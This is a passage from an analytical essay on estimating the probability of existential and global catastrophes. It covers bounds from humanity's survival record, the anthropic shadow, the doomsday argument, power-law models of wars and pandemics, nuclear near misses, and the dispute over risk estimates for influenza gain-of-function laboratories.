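The one informative supereruption is that of Toba, in Indonesia, which erupted about 74,000 years ago and was more than ten times the minimum size for a supereruption. Some researchers believe that it almost wiped out humanity, and *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) mentions a speculative hypothesis that only about 1,000 people survived. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) collect the evidence against this in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*. People in South Africa thrived both before and after the eruption, sediments from Lake Malawi show no sign of a volcanic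 winter in East Africa, and most great apes didn't suffer a collapse in numbers at the time. Because the sediments average over decades, they might not show a short disaster followed by a quick recovery. Still, humanity survived the largest eruption of the last 2 million years with stone tools, which is evidence against treating 1 in 170 as anything like the chance of extinction.

### What 200,000 years of survival can show

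Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found a way to avoid estimating each hazard separately. Humans have existed for at least 200,000 years, and a high rate of natural extinction would make that very surprising. If the annual rate of extinction from all natural causes together is μ, the chance of lasting t years is

e^(−μt)

If the annual extinction rate were 1 in 14,000, the probability of surviving 200,000 years would be e^(−200,000/14,000) ≈ e^(−14.3), or less than one in a million. At a rate of 1 in 87,000, it would be e^(−2.3), or about 10 percent. Rates above 1 in 14,000 are therefore almost impossible to reconcile with the record, and rates above 1 in 87,000 are hard to reconcile with it.

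| Annual rate | Chance of surviving 200,000 years | Chance of extinction in a century | Chance from 2027 to 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 14,000 | Less than 1 in a million | 0.71% (1 in 140) | 0.53% |
| 1 in 87,000 | About 10% | 0.11% (1 in 870) | 0.085% |

The second row gives the probability of the evidence if the true rate were 1 in 87,000, so it does not by itself justify 90 percent confidence that the rate is lower. Calculating that confidence with Bayes' theorem also requires a prior. Someone who began with equal confidence in a rate of 1 in 87,000 and a rate of almost zero would end up with about 9 percent confidence in the higher rate. They would end up with more if they had strongly suspected the higher rate from the start.

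This method is valuable because, unlike a list of hazards, it covers every natural cause, including those nobody has thought of. If some unknown natural process had been wiping out species like ours every 10,000 years, humans would almost certainly not be here, so the record limits how likely even a natural black swan can be.

These figures are upper limits, and the true rate is probably lower. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about 2 million years ago, tightens the 10 percent limit to 1 in 870,000 a year, but this treats the survival of earlier human species as our own. Evidence from other species also suggests a low rate. One of the higher estimates for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species each year, or a 1 in 560,000 yearly chance for each species, and the typical human-like species in the fossil record lasted between 600,000 and a million years. Our ancestors probably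 killed off some of those human-like species, so their natural survival times may have been longer.

The limits also help with supereruptions. At a rate of one every 17,000 years, humans have lived through about 12 of them. The paper describes this rate as above its limit of 1 in 14,000, but it is slightly below that limit, though well above 1 in 87,000. If each supereruption had an even chance of killing everyone, the probability of surviving for 200,000 years would have been about 0.3 percent. With a one in five chance, it would have been about 10 percent. A chance of 1 in 50 would have made survival likely, so this method can't rule it out. The evidence from Toba and the fossil record suggests a low figure, but that evidence is weaker.

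### Whether survivors can trust their own record

The obvious worry is survivorship bias. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, a paper about cosmic disasters and particle accelerators, points out that no observer can find that their own species has failed to survive. We might therefore see a long record of survival even if the risk had been high.

Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom named the effect the anthropic shadow in 2010. It applies to any past event that would have made observers less likely. Suppose a disaster struck half of 1,000 planets in their recent past, and observers later arose on all the undamaged planets but only a tenth of the damaged ones. Observers would then live on 550 planets, and would find traces of the disaster on only 50 of them, or 9 percent. They would think the disaster was rare, although it struck half of all planets. The effect can also make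 a disaster seem more common than it is. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* suggests that humans could evolve only because the impact that ended the dinosaurs was neither too large nor too small, in which case we were bound to find its crater.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues answer this objection using the length of the record. Suppose that a species has to take some further step, such as inventing science, before it can study its own past, and that the step might come at any time. If extinction usually came within 1,000 years, the few species that took the step would have done so unusually early, and they would look back on about 1,000 years of history, not 200,000. A long record is therefore evidence of a low extinction rate, even though only survivors can look back on one. On their simplest model, correcting for survivorship raises the 10 percent limit from 1 in 87,000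 a year to at most about 1 in 51,000, and the stricter limit from 1 in 14,000 to at most about 1 in 12,000.

The answer fails if science always takes about 200,000 years to develop. All observers would then have a long record whatever the extinction rate, so they couldn't use it to estimate that rate. The authors find this implausible because it leaves no room for luck in when science develops. At an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, a species has about a 1 in 500 million chance of lasting 200,000 years. It would be odd to accept a fluke that unlikely while insisting that no species could ever have developed science early. The authors also note that art and advanced tools were widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago but appear in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago. This shows that cultural development didn't keep to a fixed timetable, though it doesn't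 settle how early science could have begun.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas has since gone further and argued that the shadow doesn't bias estimates from the record at all. The example of the 1,000 planets shows how he could be right. If disasters were rare, nearly all of the planets would have observers instead of 550. A given planet's having observers is therefore some evidence that disasters are rare, and a correction for the missing planets is incomplete unless it counts this evidence too. If a disaster would kill everyone, and its rate doesn't affect how observers arise on the surviving planets, the chance of being here with a clean record is proportional to e^(−μt), which is the uncorrected formula. But this reasoning requires people to treat their own existence as evidence, and philosophers disagree about whether they may.

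### The doomsday argument

Whether to accept the doomsday argument, which draws a much gloomier conclusion from our place in history, depends on how the same disagreement is resolved. If you have no reason to think you were born especially early or late among all the humans who will ever live, there is a 5 percent chance that you are among the first 5 percent. So you can be 95 percent confident that the total number of humans will be less than 20 times the number born so far.

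Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now?*, turns this into an annual risk. On his version, the chance that the total number of humans will exceed k times the number born so far is 1/k, so it is as likely as not that more people have already been born than ever will be. If B people have been born and F more would be born in some future period, the chance that humanity ends during that period is

F / (B + F)

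With 100 billion births so far and 130 million a year, this comes to about 0.13 percent a year. Simpson's own estimate is about 0.2 percent a year, which at a constant rate gives 18 percent over a century, or 14 percent from 2027 to 2100. The argument is about the total number of births, so in practice it concerns extinction, although Simpson calls it a "global catastrophic risk". A war that killed half of humanity and left the rest to recover might hardly change the total.

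This is 28 times as high as the limit of 1 in 14,000 a year for natural extinction. Both figures can be right only if nearly all of the danger is new. Beard and colleagues found published versions that range from a chance below 2.5 percent that humanity won't survive another 5,100 years to a 20 percent chance that it won't survive the next century. Part of the difference presumably comes from whether the writer counts years or people, since a century with billions of people is a tiny share of the years in human history but a large share of the births.

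The main objection is that you were more likely to exist at all if many people ever live. Your birth number is 1,000 times as likely if 200 billion humans ever live as it is if 200 trillion do. But if the larger total also made you 1,000 times as likely to exist, the two effects cancel, and your birth number isn't evidence for either future.

Simpson finds this hard to believe, because it would lead everyone to conclude that they live unusually early, and most people can't belong to a small minority. He also claims his version escapes the objection. He compares civilisations to urns and people to numbered balls. Someone pours all the urns together and draws one ball, which has a low number. Any particular ball is more likely to exist if there are more balls, but the extra balls could come from more urns rather than bigger ones. Favouring a universe with more people therefore doesn't imply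 a long future for any one civilisation.

That reply works against the simple form of the objection, but his equations also show how limited the argument is. If you already knew how the sizes of the urns were distributed, the low number would only rule out urns too small to contain it. It gives further reason for pessimism only if you don't know the average size, because it then suggests that urns are generally small. So the 0.2 percent is an estimate for someone who knows almost nothing about how long civilisations last, and it should count for less as she learns more about actual hazards. Beard and colleagues similarly accept the argument as a possible source of priors, but a government couldn't use such a prior to decide which danger to work on.

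### Why new technology escapes these limits

The survival bound applies only to risks that have stayed constant or fallen over human history. Nobody had nuclear weapons for almost all of those 200,000 years, so surviving them is no evidence that nuclear weapons are safe. The same formula shows how little the relevant record can do. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years. The annual rate of extinction that would make 81 years of survival 10 percent likely is

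2.3 / 81 ≈ 2.8 percent

which amounts to a 94 percent chance over a century. Hardly anyone believes that the risk is so high, but the case against it has to come from somewhere other than our survival so far. For a technology invented last year, the record rules out almost nothing.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think man-made risks are probably larger than natural ones, and use the Cuban missile crisis as an example. President Kennedy put the odds of war in 1962 between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, his lower figure implies an extinction risk of 1 in 3,000 for that year, more than four times the strictest limit on natural risk. The one-in-a-thousand figure is an assumption and Kennedy's odds were a personal judgment, so the example shows only how easily a man-made risk could exceed all the natural ones.

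Technology can also make natural hazards worse. A small asteroid might be mistaken for a missile attack and provoke retaliation, and a new disease can now cross the world by air. The old limit still helps a little, because it shows how much modern conditions would need to have increased the risk. For example, if natural disease now has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year, modern conditions must have made it at least 14 times as dangerous as it was for our ancestors, or at least 870 times on the tightest limit.

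## Wars and pandemics: allow for rare, huge events

Wars and epidemics vary so much in size that their risk is hard to estimate, even though historians have recorded far more of them than geologists have found supereruptions. Most recorded wars and epidemics killed thousands of people, but a very few killed tens of millions. An estimator therefore needs to know both how often epidemics happen and how quickly they become rarer as the death toll rises.

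### Why averages mislead

Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, imagines a country where people's heights vary as much as the death tolls of wars. The average height is the same as in the real United States, about 1.7 metres. But 180 million people are 17 cm tall, nearly 60,000 are as tall as the tallest man on record, and one is as tall as the Empire State Building. Anyone measuring these people in random order would record long runs of tiny heights, and then a single giant would greatly raise the average.

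Epidemics follow a similar pattern. In the list of 72 that Cirillo and Taleb compiled, the median death toll is 76,000 and the mean is 4.9 million. A few enormous plagues account for most of the difference.

The usual model for such events is a power law:

P(X > x) = (x/x0)^(−α)

X is the death toll of an event, x0 is the smallest toll to which the law applies, and the exponent α determines how quickly events become rarer as they get larger. Each doubling of the death toll multiplies the probability by 2^(−α). If α is 1, events twice as large are half as common, so small and large events contribute equally to the expected number of deaths. If α is below 1, the larger events contribute more, and the theoretical mean is infinite. The average of any actual list of events is finite, but it does not approach a fixed value as the list grows.

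The true mean can't be infinite, because no war can kill more people than are alive. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, therefore stretch the scale of deaths so that the whole world population lies at infinity, fit their curve on that scale, and then convert back. For conflicts above their threshold, with deaths scaled up to today's population, this gives a mean of 37 million deaths, about twice the plain average of the recorded events. The plain average is too low because even 2,000 years of history is too short to include a representative number of the worst wars.

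### From 10 million deaths to 8 billion

Suppose we know how often an event kills at least 10 million people and want to estimate how often one would kill all 8 billion. The larger toll is 800 times the smaller, so under the power law the larger event is 800^(−α) times as frequent.

| Exponent α | Frequency of the larger event, relative to the smaller | Interval, if the smaller event comes once a century |
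|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 28 | 2,800 years |
| 1 | 1 in 800 | 80,000 years |
| 1.5 | 1 in 22,600 | 2.3 million years |

A modest change in the exponent changes the answer by a factor of 800, so the answer depends heavily on how accurately researchers can measure the exponent. Researchers also report it in different ways. Clauset's published exponent of 1.53 describes the chance of a war of exactly a given size, and subtracting 1 converts it to the α used here. Cirillo and Taleb report 1/α. In *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, the economist Robin Hanson (2007) takes his exponent for war from earlier research.

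| Source | Events | α | Share of 10-million-death events that would reach 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cirillo and Taleb | 565 conflicts, AD 1–2015 | 0.67 | 1 in 90 |
| Clauset | 95 wars between states, 1823–2003 | 0.53 | 1 in 35 |
| Hanson | Wars, from earlier research | 0.41 | 1 in 15 |
| Cirillo and Taleb | 72 epidemics since 429 BC | 0.62 | 1 in 60 |
| Corral | The same epidemics | 0.34 | 1 in 10 |

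The last column is calculated by extending the line without the cap on deaths. All the exponents are below 1, so the largest events account for most of the expected harm under every estimate.

The epidemic estimates are less precise than they look in the table. Cirillo and Taleb estimate 1/α at 1.62, with a standard error of 0.52. Within two standard errors, α could be anywhere from 0.38 to 1.72, and the share in the last column anywhere from 1 in 12 to 1 in 100,000. The power law may not be the right curve either. Corral showed that a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve, also fits the 72 epidemics. Under his log-normal, about 1 in 200 epidemics that killed 10 million would reach 8 billion, compared with 1 in 10 under his power law. The two curves are very close over most of the recorded range, so the data are little help in choosing between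 them.

The war data are better, though still rough. Cirillo and Taleb included civil wars and the mass killings under Stalin and Mao, and they admit that many of the figures are guesses. The An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China supposedly killed 13 million people, but the true number could be a tenth of that. To see how much such errors mattered, they randomly removed up to a tenth of the larger conflicts and fitted the curve again, 100,000 times. α stayed below 1 in more than 99 percent of the trials, so historians' mistakes are unlikely to have created the heavy tail.

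Clauset's figures are more reliable but narrower. He counts only battle deaths in wars between states, so he records 16.6 million deaths for the Second World War, while Cirillo and Taleb record 73 million. His power law holds only for the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths.

### Measuring epidemics by intensity

In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2021), Marani, Katul and colleagues avoid the cap on deaths by measuring an epidemic's intensity, the share of the world's population it kills per year. They studied 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945, 182 of which had usable death tolls. They left out later epidemics because vaccines and modern drugs had begun to end epidemics early. Intensity followed a power law with an α of 0.71.

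The rate of outbreaks was much less stable than the exponent. It varied ninefold over the period, and the yearly chance of an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza ranged from 0.11 to 0.89 percent. At the rate of outbreaks between 2000 and 2019, Marani and colleagues expect one that intense about every 877 years. They expect one like COVID-19, which was much less intense, every 129 years. But lockdowns and other measures held down COVID-19's death toll. If it would otherwise have killed eight times as many people, as modelling for some countries suggests, the expected interval between pandemics like it rises to 523 years, and the chance of one in a 100-year lifetime is 17 percent. They add that environmental change could triple the rate at which new diseases emerge, which would raise the lifetime chance to 44 percent.

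These figures have already changed once. The original abstract by Marani and his colleagues gave 400 years for an epidemic as intense as that of 1918, with a 95 percent interval of 332 to 489 years. The journal published a *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2023), and the current figure of 877 years lies far outside the original interval. Such an interval allows for uncertainty in the data but not for mistakes in the analysis. (A summary box in the current version still gives the lifetime chance as 38 percent.)

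### Has war declined?

All these estimates assume that the past is a guide to the future. Many people doubt this for war, because the great powers have not fought each other on the scale of the world wars since 1945, a period historians call the long peace. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), Steven Pinker argued that this peace is part of a long decline in many kinds of violence.

Cirillo and Taleb replied that nobody can establish such a decline from the record of wars. Conflicts that killed at least 5 million people came 93 years apart on average, and the gaps varied enormously, so six decades without one would be unremarkable even if nothing had changed. They also found no trend in the number of large conflicts since 1500. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), Taleb adds that people who follow yearly changes in the average will underestimate the risk. The historian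 H. T. Buckle made this mistake in 1858, less than 60 years before the First World War, when he wrote that war was steadily declining.

Pinker wrote in *Fooled by Belligerence* that he was surprised to be a target. His book had 21 pages on historians who read too much into trends in war, and about a dozen more on the thick tail of war sizes. He also thought that wars between great powers had become steadily more destructive until 1945, so he wasn't claiming a smooth decline. The economist Michael Spagat pointed out in a talk that Cirillo and Taleb use "violence" to mean only war, and that much of Pinker's book would still hold even if he were wrong about war.

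Part of the disagreement is about how to count deaths. Pinker divides them by the world's population, which makes ancient wars look worse and modern ones milder. Clauset prefers absolute numbers. He objects that dividing by population implies that wars automatically grow with the number of people on Earth, so that doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen bloodier. But absolute numbers aren't neutral either, because a world of 8 billion people has more potential victims than a world of 200 million.

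Clauset also tested whether the long peace could be luck. He called a war large if it caused at least 26,625 battle deaths. There were 19 such wars from 1823 to 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and five from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years. He then simulated many histories in which wars began in the same years as the real ones, but each war's size was drawn at random from the whole record. In 62 percent of these histories, a period at least as long as the long peace contained five large wars or fewer. The long peace would therefore be unsurprising even if the underlying risk never changed.

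He then calculated how long the peace would have to last before it counted as evidence of a real change. It would take about 100 years from 2003 if large wars continued at the slower postwar rate, and only a few decades less if there were no large wars at all.

This doesn't show that nothing changed in 1945. With only 95 wars, the test could easily miss a real improvement, and Clauset says it can rule out only a dramatic one. The test also covers the whole world, whereas "long peace" originally referred to the great powers. More wars elsewhere could hide a real peace among those powers, as Clauset notes.

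The dispute over the long peace affects an estimate to 2100 less than its tone suggests. Assuming constant risk, Clauset puts the chance of a war with as many battle deaths as the Second World War at 43 percent per century, which implies 34 percent from 2027 to 2100. The postwar rate of large wars is about 60 percent of the average for his whole period, and reducing the risk in proportion still gives 22 percent. A very low estimate would require a reason to think that the frequency of the largest wars has fallen much more than that of other large wars. Nuclear deterrence might be such a reason, but it could also fail.

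### The quarrel over single-number forecasts

Taleb's group had a related argument about COVID-19 with John Ioannidis, an epidemiologist at Stanford. In *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, Ioannidis and two colleagues criticised the record of pandemic models and urged governments to weigh the harms of lockdowns before acting on forecasts. Taleb's group replied in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020), objecting to judging the danger by whether a single predicted death toll turned out to be right. When the distribution of deaths has a heavy tail, the most likely toll can be small even when the risk is enormous.

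Cirillo and Taleb had similarly objected to comparing early deaths from COVID-19 with deaths from falling off ladders. Falls don't spread from person to person, so next year's total will be close to this year's, but infections can keep multiplying. They wanted governments to plan for extremes, as Dutch engineers did when they based the height of their dykes on the distribution of the highest sea levels rather than on the average level.

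The two sides agreed more than they seemed to. Ioannidis and his colleagues also wanted forecasters to publish a range of possible outcomes, not just a single number. They disagreed mainly about what a government should do when the range is very wide. Ioannidis's group worried about drastic measures based on poor evidence. Taleb's group favoured cheap measures and, in line with his precautionary principle, thought that poor evidence about a spreading disease was itself a reason to act early. In a footnote, Taleb's group claims that governments could have saved most of the trillions they spent if they had understood that masks protect both people in an encounter and may cut the chance of infection by more than they cut the dose of virus.

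Cirillo and Taleb are right that a predicted death toll is a poor guide to the worst case, but they go too far when they say that governments should never use epidemiological models to decide on precautions. A model might help a minister compare closing schools with closing airports, which a list of past plagues can't do. Their objection also doesn't apply to every forecast that gives a single number. The chance that an epidemic will kill at least a tenth of humanity, for example, describes the tail of the distribution, which is the part they want people to study.

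### What the record can support

The method works best for events of a size that has occurred before. The table converts the published rates into probabilities for the period 2027–2100, using 1 − e^(−rT).

| Event | Lower estimate | Higher estimate | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict killing at least 5 million (Cirillo and Taleb) | 55% | 88% | Absolute deaths, or deaths scaled to today's population |
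| Conflict killing at least 50 million (Cirillo and Taleb) | 19% | 51% | The same |
| War with as many battle deaths as the Second World War (Clauset) | 22% | 34% | Postwar rate, or rate since 1823 |
| Epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza (Marani and colleagues) | 8% | 22% | Recent rate of outbreaks, or three times that rate |

Estimates can also extend slightly beyond most of the recorded events. A war that killed a tenth of humanity would kill about 800 million people, or 16 times 50 million. Extending Cirillo and Taleb's figures by that factor gives a 3 to 12 percent chance of such a war by 2100. Losses on that scale have a possible precedent, since by their figures China's Three Kingdoms wars killed as much as 19 percent of the people then alive. Their curve for epidemics gives about 1 percent for the same threshold, which is probably too low, because many ancient epidemics went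 unrecorded and those on record struck when the world's population was much smaller.

These figures help to assess Martin Rees's forecast, which comes to about 41 percent for the same years. The record of wars could support a similar probability for a conflict that killed 50 million people, or less than 1 percent of humanity, but it gives much less support if a setback has to kill a tenth of humanity. Rees would presumably answer that his main worry is new technology, which this record hardly covers.

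### Why extinction is too far

Hanson tried to extend the curve for war to extinction, and his result depended on what he assumed about the last survivors. In one version, he assumed that a disaster kills in proportion to its strength until everyone is dead, which gives extinction a chance of roughly 1 in 1,000 a year, or about 7 percent by 2100.

In his other version, some people are much harder to kill than others, because they live far away, have stored food or are unusually healthy. As the disaster gets stronger, each increase kills fewer of the people who remain. Hanson assumed that humanity would need about 100 survivors living close together, since groups of about 70 seem to have settled both Polynesia and the Americas. In this version, the chance of a war that left fewer than 100 people was about 1 in 500,000 a year, or 0.015 percent by 2100. The two versions' estimates differ by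 a factor of 500, although the versions agree closely about every war that has happened.

Political scientists can get an answer between these two from similar data. According to *Can a war cause human extinction*, Bear Braumoeller's power law gives any one war a 3 in 10,000 chance of killing at least 8 billion people. At Clauset's average of one new war every 1.91 years, the chance of such a war by 2100 is about 1.2 percent. Braumoeller's curve has no cap, so using it also means assuming that the last billion people would be no harder to kill than the first.

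Humanity's long survival gives some reason to doubt that the curve of death tolls continues unchanged until nobody is left, at least for disease. Cirillo and Taleb's data include 25 epidemics that each killed more than about 200,000 people, an average of one every 98 years. If their curve did continue unchanged, about 1 in 310 epidemics of that size would end humanity, a yearly risk of 1 in 31,000. At that rate, humans would have had less than a 0.2 percent chance of lasting 200,000 years. The risk could be higher today than it was for our ancestors, who lived in scattered bands that infections could not easily spread between, but extending the curve doesn't show that it is.

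In a 2021 conference abstract, Marani and colleagues estimated that, if a vaccine takes a year to arrive, the average interval between pandemics that kill most of the world's population is now less than 12,000 years. That figure predates the correction to their paper. It is also not an estimate for extinction, since a pandemic that killed most people could still leave billions alive.

Past wars also ended when one side surrendered or ran out of soldiers, and plagues ended when the disease ran out of people it could easily infect. Researchers are still studying why some wars grow so large (*Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, 2025). To kill even the people in remote valleys and on distant islands, a catastrophe would probably need a mechanism that no recorded war or plague has had, such as years of darkness after a nuclear war or a pathogen designed to spread.

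## Hazards without a precedent: multiply the steps

Nobody can count past nuclear winters or engineered plagues, because there haven't been any. An estimator can still break such a catastrophe into steps, some of which have happened on their own, and give each step a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones have taken place. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole chain:

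P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

The Stanford engineer Martin Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, explains the method with the crash of a Concorde in July 2000. Nobody had died on a Concorde before, so by its record it looked like the safest airliner. Then a tyre burst on debris and ruptured a fuel tank, the fuel caught fire and the aircraft crashed. The first two steps of this new sequence had happened before. Concorde tyres had been failing at 10 to 100 times the rate of tyres on slower airliners, and more than a tenth of those failures had punctured a fuel tank. An analyst could have estimated the chances of a fire and a crash from data on other aircraft, and Hellman thinks the result might have led to the fleet being grounded.

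The method is harder to apply to existential catastrophes because the last steps have no equivalent of those other aircraft.

### Eighty-one years without a nuclear attack

For nuclear war there is a simpler estimate to compare with any chain. If the rest of 2026 passes quietly, nobody will have used a nuclear weapon in war for 81 years. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a rule for such cases. If an event has happened in s of the last n years, the chance that it happens next year is

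(s + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule assumes that, before seeing the record, we thought every annual chance between 0 and 100 percent equally likely. With no events in 81 years, it gives 1/83, or 1.2 percent, for 2027. The chance of reaching the end of 2100 without a nuclear attack is then

82/83 × 83/84 × … × 155/156 = 82/156 ≈ 0.53

so the chance of at least one attack is about 47 percent. This is itself a chain of conditional steps. Each quiet year is further evidence that the risk is low, so the estimated chance falls to 0.6 percent by 2100. Someone who forgot this and used 1.2 percent for all 74 years would get 59 percent.

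The answer depends heavily on the starting assumption. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative, gives more weight to annual chances very close to 0 or 100 percent. It puts the chance of an attack at 0.6 percent for 2027 and 28 percent by 2100. The starting date matters even more. If the count begins in 1945 and treats that year as one with an attack, because of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, Laplace's rule gives a 72 percent chance by 2100. There is good reason to leave out 1945, when only one country had the bomb and nobody could retaliate. But starting a count just after the last attack guarantees that it contains no attacks, which lowers the estimate.

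Neither prior uses anything people know about nuclear weapons beyond the number of quiet years. A chain can use more of it.

### From a crisis to a nuclear war

Hellman's *Nuclear Weapons, Risk and Hope* (2012) describes a chain of four steps that ends in a full-scale war between the United States and Russia after a crisis like the one over Cuba in 1962. He counted three events between 1960 and 2010 that could have started such a crisis, a rate of 6 percent a year.

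| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps |
|---|---|
| An event that could start a major crisis | 6% a year |
| The event leads to a crisis | 33% |
| Someone uses a nuclear weapon in the crisis | 10% to 50% |
| The first use leads to full-scale war | 10% to 50% |

Hellman's overall estimate of 0.02 to 0.5 percent a year implies the range for the last step. At a constant rate, the overall estimate amounts to a 1.5 to 31 percent chance by 2100. The first two steps together give one crisis in 50 years, presumably the Cuban crisis, so this part of the estimate depends on a single event.

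The chain covers only one way for deterrence to fail. In his later chapter, Hellman uses a simpler approach and puts the total risk at about 1 percent a year, which would add up to 52 percent by 2100. He claims only that the estimate has the right order of magnitude. He argues that even this would be useful, because a risk of 1 in 100 million a year would be acceptable and 1 in 100 would not. Beard and colleagues object that he openly picks his evidence to avoid seeming alarmist, which could make the estimate too low.

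Hellman learns more from the years without nuclear war by examining how war was avoided. He compares each year to a coin toss that has always landed on tails. The tails alone reveal little about how the coin is weighted, but a coin that teetered on its edge before falling is more worrying than one that fell flat. During the Cuban crisis, American destroyers attacked Soviet submarines without knowing that they carried nuclear torpedoes. According to a report from 2002, one captain ordered his torpedo armed and another officer talked him out of it. Hellman considers about 25 percent a reasonable estimate of the chance that the crew would have fired it. He also thinks that the worst month of the crisis, which made up 0.13 percent of the nuclear era, probably contained more than 10 percent of the era's total risk.

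A longer list of near misses can leave the estimate almost unchanged. Suppose historians find k near misses in 81 years, none of which led to a nuclear attack. The rate of near misses is then k/81 a year, and by Laplace's rule the chance that the next one leads to an attack is 1/(k + 2). Multiplying the two gives 1.0 percent a year with 10 near misses and 1.2 percent with 60. Each new case makes near misses look more common, but it is also evidence that people usually stop them in time.

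The list helps only if we can judge how close each case came to catastrophe, and those judgments often rest on little evidence. In 1999 a British general in Kosovo refused an American general's order because he feared it would lead to fighting with Russian troops. Hellman suggests a first estimate of 50 percent for the chance that the British general would have agreed with the order, because one of the two generals supported it. The political scientist Andrew Bennett adds that lists of close calls will stay biased and incomplete while governments keep records secret, though a better list could help set a lower limit on the risk.

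A constant rate also hides changes from year to year. In *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (October 2022), Hellman compared the world before Russia's invasion of Ukraine to someone who played Russian roulette once every 15 years. He thought the war had increased this to once a year. With a six-chamber revolver, the annual risk rises from about 1 percent to 17 percent. The chance of four years without a nuclear war would be 48 percent at the higher rate and 96 percent at the lower one, so surviving them would be only weak evidence that he was wrong.

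None of these figures is the probability of an existential catastrophe. A country might use one weapon and stop. Hellman uses "nuclear war" and "full-scale nuclear war" interchangeably in his chapter, though he accepts that a nuclear war could stay limited. Two more steps are therefore necessary after the first use:

P(existential catastrophe) = P(use) × P(full-scale war | use) × P(existential | full-scale war)

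The two priors give a probability of 28 to 47 percent for nuclear use by 2100, and Hellman's range of 10 to 50 percent can serve as the probability of the second step. The product is between 0.03 and 0.24 percent if one full-scale war in 100 would be existential, and between 0.3 and 2.4 percent if one in 10 would be. Both values for the last step are assumptions, because scientists still dispute how severe a nuclear winter would be and nobody knows whether the survivors could recover.

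This chain also leaves out some routes. India and Pakistan together have about 300 nuclear weapons, and Hellman cites studies estimating that a war between them could kill up to a billion people by darkening the sky. He thinks such a war would also make one between the larger powers more likely.

### Two estimates 40 million times apart

The two rival estimates of the risk from laboratory research on influenza came from a model with only two steps, a worker catching the virus and the infection spreading beyond the laboratory:

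P(pandemic) = P(laboratory infection) × P(spread | laboratory infection)

In *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, Lipsitch and Inglesby defend the higher estimate. American laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of security, reported four infections between 2004 and 2010. Dividing four by 2,044 laboratory-years of work gives a rate of about 0.2 percent per laboratory per year. Lipsitch and Inglesby consider this a lower limit because the 2,044 includes years of work at other security levels. They put the chance of uncontrolled spread at 5 to 60 percent. *Gain-of-Function Research* reports the product as a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance of a pandemic per laboratory per year. According to Undark, they estimate that such a pandemic would kill between 20 million and 1.6 billion people.

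In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, the virologist Ron Fouchier started from the same accident reports and concluded that his own laboratory in Rotterdam, where 10 people had access, would cause an infection that spread to others less than once every 33 billion years. The table shows each of the changes that produced this result.

| Fouchier's change | Divides the risk by | Lipsitch and Inglesby's reply |
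|---|---|---|
| Counts only infections with viruses | 4 | He still counts the years of work on bacteria |
| Counts by person, for 10 people instead of an average of 34 | 3.4 | People with permission to enter may spend little time inside |
| Better equipment and training | 10 | The number is arbitrary, though some allowance is fair |
| Vaccinated staff | 2.9 | The accident record already reflects this for many pathogens |
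| Antiviral drugs after an accident | 5 | The same |
| Infected workers give off less virus | 100 | 5 to 8 is more realistic, if someone notices in time |
| Quarantine | 100 | No data support this, and someone has to notice in time |
| The virus spreads less easily between people | 2 | He had earlier called it very dangerous |

Together these factors divide the risk by about 40 million. The two factors of 100 account for more than half of the gap on a logarithmic scale, and neither comes from a count of accidents.

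Fouchier also made a statistical mistake when he argued that no viral infections in 70,000 person-years meant a rate below 1 in 70,000. A rate of exactly 1 in 70,000 would still have a 37 percent chance of producing no infections over that period. Lipsitch and Inglesby point out that the 95 percent upper limit after n years with no events is about 3/n, because (1 − 3/n)^n is roughly 0.05. This would triple his limit, a small change compared with the other disagreements.

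His more serious mistake was to multiply the effects of safeguards that can fail together. Drugs and quarantine both depend on somebody noticing the accident. Suppose one infection in 10 goes unnoticed and nothing then reduces the spread. Even if the two factors of 100 are right for the other nine infections, the average reduction is about tenfold, not 10,000-fold. Vaccination would still help a little in the unnoticed cases. Lipsitch and Inglesby mention three accidents at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in which staff sent out dangerous material that they believed was harmless. No safeguard inside the original laboratory could have protected the people who received it.

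Fouchier was right that his laboratory isn't average. But even if we accept his factor of 10 for equipment and his critics' most generous figure of 8 for reduced spread, the risk is between 1 in 800,000 and 1 in 80,000 a year, still hundreds of thousands of times his estimate. The critics' figures aren't precise either. When they used a different set of accident data, they estimated a risk of 0.05 to 0.6 percent a year for each full-time worker, higher than their other estimate for a whole laboratory.

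The risk also depends on the number of laboratories. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* counts 14 that were working on modified bird flu viruses in 2017. If 14 such laboratories operated until 2100, the chance of a pandemic would be 10 to 65 percent at Lipsitch and Inglesby's rates and at most about 1 in 32 million at Fouchier's. Klotz (2015) argued that even a 0.03 percent chance of an escape was far too high, and that this figure was already based on the assumption that every laboratory in the field was as careful as Fouchier's. As an illustration, he assumed a 10 percent chance that an escape becomes a pandemic. Multiplying these two chances by the range of deaths that Undark reports gives an expected 600 to 48,000 deaths.

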